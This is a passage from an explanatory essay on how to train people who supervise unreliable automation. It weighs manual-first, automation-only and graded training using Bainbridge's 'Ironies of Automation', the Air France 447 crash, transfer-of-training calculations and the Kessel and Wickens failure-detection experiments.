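# Training people to supervise unreliable automation: manual practice first, or automated systems only?

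## What does a supervisor of automation have to be able to do?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed. Control-room operators in chemical plants and power stations do this, as do airline pilots for most of a long flight. The term comes from engineering. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically.

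Some people think future supervisors should first do the task by hand, or at least on simpler equipment, because the automation will one day fail and somebody will have to step in. Others think they should practise on the automated system from the start, because that is the system they will run. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of the job people have in mind.

### Four abilities

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided supervision into planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. For the purposes of training, four abilities cover most of this:

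- Routine use of the automation means planning the work, entering the right instructions and choosing the right mode.
- Failure detection means noticing that the automation, or the system it controls, has stopped working as it should.
- Diagnosis means working out what has gone wrong.
- Takeover is the moment when the supervisor resumes the task by hand. Being able to take over means keeping the system under control from that moment on.

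A supervisor can be excellent at one of these skills and poor at the rest, partly because supervisors practice some far more than others. An operator uses the automation every day but, if it is reliable, may go years without having to detect a failure, diagnose it or take over. A spotless record over those years is evidence of little beyond routine skill.

Faults are hard to detect partly because human attention is limited. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on process control that also draws on aviation, cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a slow leak and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each minute, the displayed level stays normal until the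 valve can open no further.

A supervisor may notice a fault without understanding it. Bainbridge cited research on training plant operators in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some kinds of fault. This training did not prepare them for faults they had never seen, or for choosing what to do next.

Taking over also requires skill in manual control. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new output level by hand, they make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the target. When inexperienced operators do it, the output swings above and below the target, and each correction creates the need for another. An operator can diagnose a fault correctly and still cause these swings. Manual skill may keep the system safe while somebody finds out what has broken, but it does not identify the fault.

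### Manual skill, cognitive skill and current awareness

Bainbridge separated the manual skill needed to take over and stabilise a process from the cognitive skill needed to diagnose it. Manual skill is largely a matter of how far to move a control, and when. Cognitive skill rests on a mental model, a person's working knowledge of how the system behaves, which the person uses to predict it and to notice when it behaves wrongly. In Bainbridge's view such knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so that classroom theory without practical exercises mostly fails to stick. (Whether the exercises must be manual ones is a large part of the dispute.)

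Unlike both kinds of skill, awareness of what the process is currently doing cannot last from one working day to the next. An operator who is controlling a process keeps a mental picture of what it has just done, what it will probably do next, and which actions are still pending. Bainbridge called this picture working storage and stressed that it takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

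A supervisor who lacks that picture because the automation has been doing the work is out of the loop. This can happen to an expert as easily as to a beginner. No training course can supply the picture in advance, because it concerns the state of one system over the last few minutes. Training can at most teach people how to maintain the picture or rebuild it quickly.

How much a supervisor needs an up-to-date picture of the process depends on how fast things go wrong. If a plant can safely drift for several minutes, the operator has time to investigate and think. When there is less time, Bainbridge suggested that thoroughly drilled manual responses might give the operator more. When a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, even an operator with a perfect picture would be too late, whatever their training, so Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response instead.

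### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 showed some of these abilities but not others. On 1 June 2009 their aircraft, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two copilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The displayed speeds became wrong, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning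 its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The BEA found no reason to fault the way the crew had managed the flight path up to that point, so routine use was not the problem. The crew also detected the original failure. They were alerted to the disconnection, and about eleven seconds later the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. Diagnosis failed twice. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and nobody recognised the stall, although a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Takeover also failed, with worse consequences. According to a simulation in the BEA's investigation, without the copilot's inputs the aircraft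 would have rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. With nearly 11,000 flying hours, he was the most experienced person on the flight deck, but he had missed the critical events. The BEA judged that he would have had to question the copilots about the sequence of events, and there was no time for that. He lacked current awareness of the flight because he had been on a rest break, not because of the automation.

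All three pilots had flown by hand. The captain had taken his commercial test on a small Cessna in the 1970s and had qualified as a private flying instructor. The copilot in the left-hand seat had renewed a rating for single-engine piston aircraft in 2005. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who pulled the nose up, held a private licence and a glider licence. But neither copilot had trained in flight to handle an airliner manually at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, knowing that a stall was coming. The right-seat copilot had done a simulator exercise on false airspeeds four months before the accident, but it was set just after take-off and included none of the failure messages that filled the screen over the Atlantic.

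Someone who favours early manual training can read this as a crew with too little manual practice. An opponent can answer that all three had learned to fly by hand first, that this did not save them, and that they needed practice with this failure in this aircraft. The accident doesn't show which of them is right, because no comparable crew with a different training history faced the same emergency. The BEA also listed causes other than training: the lack of any clear display that the airspeeds disagreed, guidance bars on the screens that may have encouraged the pilots to keep the nose up, and a stall warning that the crew could easily have taken for a false alarm.

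The closest thing to a comparison is the BEA's review of thirteen other airspeed losses on Airbus A330s and A340s. All thirteen aircraft stayed within the flight envelope, but the BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews had not correctly identified the problem. Weak diagnosis was therefore common, and in these fairly short episodes it was survivable as long as the pilots kept the aircraft on a sensible path. This is decent evidence that diagnosis and takeover are separate abilities. The review doesn't show which order of training is best, because it didn't cover how the crews had learned to fly.

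In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, overturning their 2023 acquittal (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that the companies should have addressed sooner. The ruling doesn't settle whether manual practice should come first, because training can be inadequate in either order.

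### Three kinds of programme

In manual-first training, the learner does the task by hand before supervising a machine that does it. The Air France crew had broadly this background, having progressed from light aircraft to airliners. In automation-only training, the learner practises only with the automation working or simulated, and never learns the whole task by hand. Graded training starts on manual or less automated equipment and adds automation in stages. A trainee plant operator might begin by adjusting every valve, then hand temperature control over to the automation, then pressure control, and end by supervising the whole process.

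Automation-only training can include failures. An instructor can inject faults into a simulator, and the learner can practise spotting them, tracing them and shutting the system down. It is also possible for manual-first training to include no failures at all. Comparing a manual-first course full of emergencies with an automation-only course that has none therefore mostly measures the value of practising emergencies.

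### Measuring what carries over

Transfer of training is the effect, good or bad, of practice on one task on learning or performing another. The usual way to measure it is to see how much training time the earlier practice saves. Let C be the time that learners need to reach the required standard on the automated system without prior practice, and E the time they need with it. Then:

- percentage saved = (C − E) / C
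- transfer effectiveness = (C − E) / hours of prior practice

Povenmire and Roscoe used this kind of design with beginners in a private-pilot course at the University of Illinois in 1971–72. They randomly assigned students to receive 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground-based trainer, alongside lessons in a light aircraft, and each student flew as many hours as they needed to complete the course. The group with no trainer hours provided the value of C, and each of the other groups provided its own value of E. The same arithmetic applies when the early practice is manual and the later system is automated, although this experiment did not involve automation.

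In an invented example, learners with no manual practice need 10 hours to qualify on an automated system, while learners who first spend 4 hours controlling the process by hand need only 7. Manual practice saves 3 of the 10 hours, or 30%, and the transfer effectiveness is 3 / 4 = 0.75. This is clear positive transfer, but the second group trains for 4 + 7 = 11 hours in total, one hour more than the first.

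The table adds a third invented group, which does 8 manual hours and then needs 6 on the automated system.

| Manual hours | Hours on automated system | Total hours | Percentage saved | Transfer effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 40% | 0.50 |

The percentage saved keeps rising with more manual practice, but each added hour of practice saves less time. The second block of 4 manual hours saves only one hour, a ratio of 0.25 for that block. This is a good reason to test several amounts of prior practice, as Povenmire and Roscoe did, because a single figure for transfer from manual work can't show how much transfer depends on the amount of practice.

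Manual practice shortens total training time only if transfer effectiveness is above 1, that is, if each manual hour saves more than an hour later. Below 1, it can still save money if manual hours are cheap. In the 4-hour case, it saves money if a manual hour costs less than three quarters as much as an hour on the automated system, which is quite plausible when comparing a small aircraft with an airliner simulator. Both measures can also be negative. If the manual group had needed 11 hours on the automated system, the saving would be −10%, because their habits would have interfered with learning the new system.

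The meaning of these figures depends on what "the required standard" tests. If learners qualify by running the automation through a normal shift, C and E measure only the learning of routine use. A 30% saving then doesn't show whether the manual group would notice a failed sensor sooner, trace the fault correctly or hold the plant steady afterwards. Manual practice can transfer and still take more time overall, as it does in the example. The 11-hour course justifies its extra hour only if its graduates do better when something fails. To test this, an experimenter would need to put both groups through the same failures, and should also give the automation-only group an eleventh hour, preferably spent practising failures.

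## What are the arguments for and against starting by hand?

Many arguments for starting by hand go back to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on process control. She wrote about operators who had handed most of their manual work to a controller, and what they could still do when it failed. She did not recommend manual-first training or compare it with anything else.

### Bainbridge's argument

Manual skill fades without use. Bainbridge thought that its finer points suffer most, so a once-skilled operator who has only been watching a controller "may now be an inexperienced one". When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction. Whoever takes over therefore needs more skill than the average operator and a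 lighter workload.

Long-term knowledge of the process suffers too. Operators who work out for themselves how to control a plant collect ideas about what the process might do, and use these to invent strategies. They need the same ideas when something happens that no procedure covers. People who only mind the machine get little of the practice that builds such knowledge, and they struggle to recall what they did learn. (Bainbridge compared it with a school subject that you once passed an exam in and haven't thought about since.)

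Such operators are also not controlling the process themselves, so if they must act fast, they have very little information to act on. Bainbridge called this a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

In a single sentence about later generations, she reported "some concern" that the automated plants of the time, which former manual operators watched over, were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. She gave no data for this. To maintain skill, she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea is laughable, giving them simulator practice. Either remedy could follow almost any beginners' course.

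By late 2016 some 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge's paper, according to Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed later accidents that fit Bainbridge's predictions and concluded that the problems remain unsolved. More recently, Reinbold (2025), in *Ironies of Agentic AI*, expects that AI agents will still need people, in harder conditions than before, and *AI and the ironies of automation* applies most of Bainbridge's observations to current AI-based automation. The accidents Strauch reviewed are good evidence that the problem is real, but they do little to show that manual-first training solves it, because most of them involve commercial pilots, who typically learn on aircraft with little or no automation.

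### For starting by hand

**Acting on a system teaches learners how it responds.** A learner who opens a valve and sees the pressure overshoot learns about a delay that is hard to show in a diagram. Kessel and Wickens tested whether such experience helps people detect failures. But learners can also act and get feedback without manual control, by changing the automatic controller's target, predicting what the plant will do and checking the prediction.

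Manual work also leaves out much of what a supervisor needs to know. In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt, an airline pilot and simulator instructor, suggests that "lack of understanding more than flight skill loss could be the problem" in recent airline accidents. She gives the example of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 that lost both engines because of a fuel leak. The first signs were low oil temperature, low oil quantity and high oil pressure, which confused the crew. When they got a warning that the fuel was out of balance, they carried out the balancing procedure from memory, skipped the check for a leak, and sent the remaining fuel out through the leak.

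Petitt thinks that pilots who understood how fuel and oil exchange heat in the engine would have looked at the fuel flow much sooner. Degani, Barshi and Shafto, whose analysis Petitt was answering, blamed the aircraft's displays. Flying by hand doesn't teach pilots about heat exchange, so manual practice, though probably a good way to learn about delays and overshoots, is probably a poor way to learn how the inside of a machine fits together.

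**Taking over from automation requires skill at doing the task by hand.** Strauch describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander, and they raised its steering limit to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns had grown, so the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand. Each correction made the next swing larger, until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The two captains ran back and steadied it.

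This is close to what Bainbridge had predicted for someone who takes over without practice or a picture of what is going on. But some supervisors never need to steady the system by hand. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, Bainbridge wanted it to stop automatically, and manual skill may be worth very little to its supervisor. The premise is stronger for ships, aircraft and plants that somebody has to keep under control while looking for the fault. Even on the cruise ship, investigators listed inadequate training in the navigation system among the contributing causes.

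**How much people rely on automation depends partly on their confidence in their own manual control.** Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave parts of the plant to three automatic controllers or do the work manually, and they rated both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on these ratings and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, summarise a later paper by Lee and Moray as finding that people often do without automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

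The argument for early manual practice is that someone who has never controlled the plant has little basis for that confidence. But Lee's model describes when people use automation, not whether they are right to. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Manual experience can also make people overconfident. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of pilots who believed they were still highly skilled at instrument flying, but who flew every manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline transport pilot. People need recent feedback to judge their own ability, and a manual course taken years ago doesn't provide it.

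**A good safety record among supervisors with manual experience doesn't show how well people without it would do.** Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. Strauch, writing more than three decades later, could report only one fatal US commercial jet accident since 2009. But nearly all the people supervising those automated aircraft had first flown simpler ones, so the record can show only that automation is safe when its supervisors have a manual background.

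It doesn't follow that supervisors without that background would do badly. Enough time has also passed to check Bainbridge's warning about later generations of operators. If control rooms had depended on the skills of former manual operators, accidents might have become more frequent as those operators retired, but Strauch reports that they became less frequent at refineries and nuclear power stations. This is only weak evidence against the warning. Strauch credits the improvement partly to more reliable equipment, better procedures and better training, so supervisors may have had fewer failures to deal with.

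### For practising only on the automated system

Few writers on pilot training defend automation-only training. The premises behind it come largely from critics of existing courses, who were writing about pilots who already had plenty of manual flying experience.

**Supervising automation takes different skills from doing the task by hand.** In *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a preliminary study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, Wood (2004) distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Pilots learned manual flying as know-how, but learned the autopilot and flight computer mostly as facts for multiple-choice exams. Instructors told them they would pick up the rest in service. Examiners checked manual flying against detailed tolerances, but had to evaluate control through the automation only once every three years, with no stated standard. Wood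 concluded that pilots "lack the right type of knowledge" to control the flight path with automation, even in normal conditions.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) give a more general reason in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They criticise the common assumption that designers can replace a person with a machine without changing the rest of the work. When the parts of a system interact, replacing one changes the others, so the supervisor's job isn't simply the old job with some tasks removed.

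All this strongly supports practising with the automation, but gives much weaker support for practising only with it. Hollnagel and Dekker also repeat Bainbridge's point that monitors can't be unskilled, because "they wouldn't know what they were looking at". The two sides disagree about whether a supervisor could learn what to look at from the automated system alone.

**Old habits can interfere.** In incident reports from 2002 and 2003, Wood noticed crews who responded to speed changes in turbulence by disconnecting the autopilot and raising or lowering the nose to control speed. The aircraft then left its assigned altitude. Wood thought that pilots who understood the automation better could probably have avoided flying by hand. This observation is only suggestive. Wood had not yet classified the reports, and leaving the assigned altitude was often the reason for filing one, so crews who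 disconnected the autopilot and held their altitude would mostly be missing.

There are also emergencies in which the old habit is right. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine while cruising on autopilot in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the crew recovered it. The investigators suggested that the captain would probably have avoided the dive by disconnecting the autopilot at once and flying by hand. Pilots therefore need to learn when to take over, but Wood found that training courses had not made this a well-defined goal.

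**Training hours are limited.** Hours spent flying by hand leave fewer for learning the modes of a flight computer, and employers are reluctant to pay for both. Strauch points out that training costs money and earns none, and quotes the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 finding that "in many cases the pilots train themselves during unsupervised line operations". Petitt asked 38 fellow Airbus pilots about their first A330 flight test, and 35 said they had never felt so unprepared in any other aircraft. The poll was informal, but its result agrees with Wood's complaint.

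The strength of this objection to manual practice depends on what the hours cost and who pays for them. An hour in a light aircraft during basic training doesn't take an hour from an airline's simulator. Bainbridge would have rejected the training budget itself, since she suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

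Hollnagel and Dekker object to the idea that people should have only the competence their job requires. They trace it to Frederick Taylor's scientific management and use an older phrase for it, "making humans shorter". Their recent example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. In two fatal accidents, software that the pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down. This is a good objection to a minimal automation-only course, but it doesn't support manual-first training, because those pilots lacked knowledge of the automation. Hollnagel and Dekker are also wary of relying on training to make people fit a machine. A sceptic about manual training could use that point to ask why a designer should build a system that needs such rare and expensive skills.

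**Some systems can't be run by hand.** A computer may weigh more variables and act faster than any operator could. Bainbridge accepted that an operator can't check such decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even manual control may be partly automated. Petitt explains that a pilot flying a modern airliner manually points the aircraft in a direction, and the aircraft trims itself and works out the most efficient way to get there.

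But a learner can practise by hand on a simulation of only part of the system. Bainbridge thought a "very primitive" simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only accurate fast reactions required a realistic one. For example, a trainee could control a simulated tank with two valves before supervising a plant with thousands of valves. This would teach how levels and flows behave, but probably little about how thousands of control loops affect one another.

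**Early manual skill fades.** Bainbridge's own argument counts against manual-first training here, because supervisors who lose their manual skill after several years of watching may have gained very little from the early course. In a 1998 Australian survey cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, 43% of pilots said that their manual flying had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. Supporters of manual practice can answer that restoring a faded skill may be quicker than learning a new one, and that knowledge of the process may outlast the manual skill. Working with the automation is unlikely to make up for the lost manual practice. According to AirlineRatings, the airline association IATA said in 2019 that flying on automation all the time doesn't build manual flying skill and could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble.

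**Simulators can expose trainees to rare failures.** An instructor can simulate more sensor failures in an afternoon than an operator of a reliable plant might meet in years. Bainbridge recommended simulators for this purpose, but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore wanted trainees to learn general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

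Practice can also become stale. When an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours the operators believed they were seeing a harmless gap in the flow of oil. They restarted the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the break. According to Strauch, the operators' simulator training had become routine and had not prepared them for this. Petitt cites an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams in which pilots handled abnormal events worse when the events surprised them.

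Choosing which failures to use in training is hard. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, criticise researchers for being unclear about which kinds of failure are suitable for testing how people respond, and propose a classification. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, consider that classification useful for designing training scenarios and add another of their own. This difficulty doesn't favour manual practice, because a person working by hand doesn't meet unknown faults on demand either. Automation-only training seems better at supplying failures to practise on, provided that the instructor keeps changing the scenarios and doesn't announce them.

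### For adding automation in stages

Supporters of graded training accept that learners need to act on the system and that supervising it is a separate job. They hope to teach both by starting with equipment simple enough to understand.

Wood explains why starting by hand works for beginners in aviation. The first aircraft has few systems, so an instructor can explain them fully. The weather is usually good, there is no commercial pressure, and the exams and flight tests match what the student has to do. In Wood's account, the problems start later, when students are taught the autopilot as one more system to memorise, like the hydraulics.

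Less automated equipment also lets people see workings that later equipment hides. Petitt recalls that Boeing 727 crews had to draw the electrical system and diagnose malfunctions while flying by hand, whereas a modern airliner diagnoses itself and lists the steps to take. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process if the display was so good that they never had to think about it.

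Wood describes an approach to Addis Ababa during which a radio beacon was giving a false signal. The flight computer took its position from that beacon, so the two agreed. The crew discounted a second beacon that disagreed, and the aircraft was at least 4.5 nautical miles off course when a ground-proximity warning sounded. Wood thought the disagreement would have stood out more if the crew had been flying from the beacons directly. On the graded view, learners should get used to comparing such sources before software combines them.

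Rigner and Dekker (2000), in *Sharing the burden of flight deck automation training*, wanted pilots to learn about automation sooner. Airlines were teaching it mostly in the courses that move pilots to a new aircraft type, which left little room for learning how the pilot's role had changed. Rigner and Dekker proposed moving some of this teaching into early pilot training, with airlines specifying what the schools should cover and helping to design the courses. Petitt also wants training phases that build on one another, partly to avoid giving learners more new information than they can hold in mind. One airline in Wood's study also introduced functions in phases across a whole fleet, leaving some functions of a new aircraft unused at first, then training pilots to use them as experience grew.

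Graded training is harder to organise than either alternative. It needs several kinds of equipment, instructors who know each kind, and agreement between organisations about who teaches what. Some of the objections to manual-first training also apply to it. Manual skill from the early stages will fade, and a habit that suits one stage may be wrong for the next.

### What would count against each position

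Manual-first training would lose most of its justification if people who had never done the task by hand coped with unannounced failures as well as people who had started by hand, given the same total hours of training. The failures would have to include faults that neither group had practised. Both groups would have to notice the fault, find its cause and, where the system can't be stopped, keep it steady. The result would also have to hold after a year or more of ordinary supervision, when both groups were out of practice.

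The opposite result would count against automation-only training, especially if extra hours of practicing failures on the automated system didn't close the gap. Experiments that remove the automation after training test part of this. They show whether learners can do the work alone, but not whether they would have noticed that the automation had gone wrong.

Graded training is worth its extra cost only if it produces better results than a short manual course followed directly by full automation. If learners did equally well either way, the intermediate equipment would be a waste of money. The case for graded training would be weaker still if its learners made more mistakes after each change of equipment and took longer to qualify, yet handled failures no better.

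## Do people who have controlled a system by hand detect its failures better?

A pilot flying by hand may feel the aircraft pull to one side before any instrument shows a problem. One possible reason is that the pilot is controlling the aircraft at that moment, and so gets information through the controls that somebody watching an autopilot may lack. Another is that years of controlling aircraft may have taught the pilot what normal handling is like.

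Any advantage that comes from years of experience is relevant to training. An advantage that people have only while at the controls doesn't help supervisors, however they learned the job, because they aren't controlling the system when the automation fails. It does matter when deciding how much of the task to automate. Most experiments on failure detection compare people who are controlling the system with people who are only watching. One experiment at the University of Illinois also compared watchers who had controlled the system before with watchers who hadn't.

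### The Kessel and Wickens experiment

*The Internal Model*, a 1979 report by Kessel and Wickens, describes an experiment with 18 male students. (The abstract gives 16, but the method section and the later journal article give 18.) A target moved along a fairly predictable path on a small screen, and a cursor had to follow it. A joystick moved the cursor, while a random disturbance pushed it off course.

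The stick's position normally controlled mostly the cursor's speed, but after a failure it controlled mostly the cursor's acceleration. In engineering notation, the response was (1 − a)/s + a/s², where the first term turns stick position into speed, the second turns it into acceleration, and a failure suddenly raised a from 0.3 to 0.9. Someone who then held the stick slightly to the right would see the cursor move faster and faster, and would have to reverse the stick well before the cursor reached the target. The computer introduced failures only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise a visible jump could have revealed them.

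Controllers did the tracking themselves. Monitors watched the same kind of display while a simulated autopilot tracked with a delay and small random errors, as a person would. Participants who noticed a failure pulled a trigger on the stick, which restored the normal response. If they missed it, the system began to return to normal automatically after six seconds.

The experiment lasted six consecutive days, and each of the three groups followed a different sequence:

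| Group | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control by hand | Monitor |
| 2 | Monitor | Control by hand |
| 3 | Monitor | Monitor |

Participants trained on the first day of each three-day session. They practised at length with both the normal and the failed system, then watched demonstrations of the change and practised detecting it. On each of the other two days they did 15 trials of 150 seconds, with about five failures per trial. In ten of those trials they also had to keep a second, unstable cursor centred with the left hand, a task meant to use up spare attention. They got feedback on their detection after every trial and could earn extra money by doing well.

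### How the scoring worked

Kessel and Wickens measured accuracy by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which takes into account both the failures people caught and their false alarms. Counting only the caught failures would give a high score to anyone who pulled the trigger all the time. The area is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who catches every failure without any false alarms.

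Wickens and Kessel (1977) used the same tracking task in an earlier study, *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, and counted a trigger pull within six seconds of a failure as a hit. They divided the rest of the trial into six-second intervals and counted how many contained a false alarm. A 150-second trial with five failures would have five intervals for hits and twenty for false alarms. They calculated the area from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

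The later experiment combined this area with the average delay before people responded:

- score = 10 × area under the ROC curve − latency in seconds

A monitor with an area of 0.88 and an average latency of 3.3 seconds would score 8.8 − 3.3 = 5.5. A controller with an area of 0.92 and a latency of 2.8 seconds would score 9.2 − 2.8 = 6.4. Perfect accuracy with no delay would score 10, and guessing with a five-second delay would score 0.

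In the formula, an extra 0.1 of area counts as much as one second. Kessel and Wickens acknowledged that these units were somewhat arbitrary. The operator of a plant that can safely drift for ten minutes would probably give much more weight to accuracy.

### Controlling now

In the first session, controllers scored well above monitors (F = 18.4, p < .001). F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups really performed alike. Controllers were both faster and more accurate.

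Controllers again outscored monitors in the second session, after each group had spent three days in the other role (F = 6.76, p < .05). Three days of manual practice therefore didn't make monitors score as well as people at the controls.

The evidence that controllers are faster is stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate. In the earlier study, five flight students took turns controlling and monitoring. They responded much faster when controlling but missed more failures. On trials without the side task, they caught an average of about 48% of failures when controlling and 69% when monitoring, and gave slightly fewer false alarms when controlling. All five caught more failures when monitoring.

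Kessel and Wickens suggested that alternating between the two roles harmed the flight students' performance as controllers. People who are also learning to monitor may keep relying on what they see, and so pay too little attention to what they feel through the stick. In the later experiment, where people learned one role at a time, the controllers' lead was about five times as large.

### Having controlled before

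After three days of manual control, Group 1 scored higher as monitors than people who monitored in their first session (F = 5.19, p < .05). Kessel and Wickens concluded that manual practice had given Group 1 a mental model that they could still use when the autopilot took over the tracking.

The result only just reached significance. The published statistics imply two groups of six people, so F had to exceed 4.96 to be significant at the 5% level. The analysis used only the trials without the side task.

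A more serious problem is that the two groups had different amounts of practice. When the former controllers began to monitor, they had already spent three days with the display, the target's path and the failures, all of which were new to the first-session monitors. It would be fairer to compare Group 1 with Group 3 on days 4 to 6, when both groups were monitoring and had spent the same number of days on the experiment. Kessel and Wickens included Group 3 as a control but report no significance test of that comparison.

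Kessel and Wickens used Group 3 indirectly instead. Its members did not improve significantly between their first and second sessions, so they thought familiarity was unlikely to explain Group 1's higher scores. The argument is reasonable, and the improvement they attributed to manual practice was considerably larger than any change in Group 3. But six people can improve without the change reaching significance, and finding a significant result in one comparison but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. Practice at monitoring also had some effect, because monitors improved from the first experimental day of a session to the second.

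The earlier experiment also casts doubt on whether manual practice makes people better monitors. All five flight students had practised manual control, so if it helped, they should have monitored better than the beginners in the later experiment. Kessel and Wickens found that monitoring performance in the two experiments was virtually identical. They took this to mean that learning to control hadn't disturbed the flight students' monitoring, but the result also gives no sign that it had helped. The comparison is weak because each group had only five or six people and the training schedules differed. Alternating between roles may also teach less than three solid days of manual control.

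Practice at monitoring had little effect on later manual control. People who had monitored for three days controlled better at first than people with no earlier practice, but the difference had disappeared by the second experimental day and was not significant overall. The experiment had no group that controlled in both sessions, so it can't show whether three days of manual practice would have prepared people better.

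These results are modest evidence that manual practice helps people to monitor the same system. Even without the doubts about the control group, I would not consider them stronger evidence, because the conditions were so favourable to transfer. Group 1 moved from controlling to monitoring overnight, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit would survive a year of supervision. Every failure was the same change in the same system, and participants had practised with it beforehand. They also knew that failures were coming, roughly one every 30 seconds, which is far more often than in any reliable plant. They only had to pull a trigger, not find the cause or regain control.

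The manual practice also included steering the failed system, so a manual course in which nothing goes wrong might not have the same effect. Controllers caught more failures too, and each correct trigger pull confirmed what a failure looked like. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing more confirmed failures. An instructor could confirm more failures for monitors by pointing out the ones they miss.

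### What controllers know that monitors don't

Wickens and Kessel had several reasons to expect controllers to detect failures better. A controller knows exactly what command the system has received and can compare it with the response. If something seems odd, the controller can move the stick to see how the system responds. Controllers can also feel their own movements, so when the system changes and they begin to correct for it, they may notice that their hand is doing something different.

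Wickens and Kessel also saw disadvantages to manual control. Steering takes up attention. A person who adapts successfully to a failure can also hide it, as an automatic controller can, because the cursor stays on target and the display looks normal. The only remaining sign is what the person feels in their hand, and Wickens and Kessel thought that people tend to trust their eyes over their hands when the two disagree.

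Wickens and Kessel analysed which signals came before the flight students' responses and attributed most of the controllers' advantage to bodily feedback. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, that Wickens and Kessel later gave participants a joystick with either 520 grams of resistance or none. If bodily feedback were responsible for the advantage, participants should have done worse without resistance, but they didn't. This suggests that the force on the hand doesn't matter, but it is weaker evidence against bodily feedback in general, because people can still feel where their hand is and how it moves when a stick slides freely.

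Bodily feedback can't explain why former controllers would make better monitors, because they no longer received any while monitoring. Something they learned while controlling must have helped them to read the screen. In their journal article on the experiment, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) report that monitors with and without manual experience relied on different perceptual cues. This supports their view that manual practice changes what people look for. It may also be possible to teach those cues directly to people who have never controlled the system by hand, but none of the three groups tested that.

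### Pilots who missed failures while flying by hand

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite of what Kessel and Wickens found about the effect of controlling a system while watching for failures. Fifteen professional pilots flew simulated landings with no outside visibility. The autopilot controlled everything on some approaches, and on others the pilot flew the left-right axis, the up-down axis or both by hand. A failure could occur in either axis or not at all.

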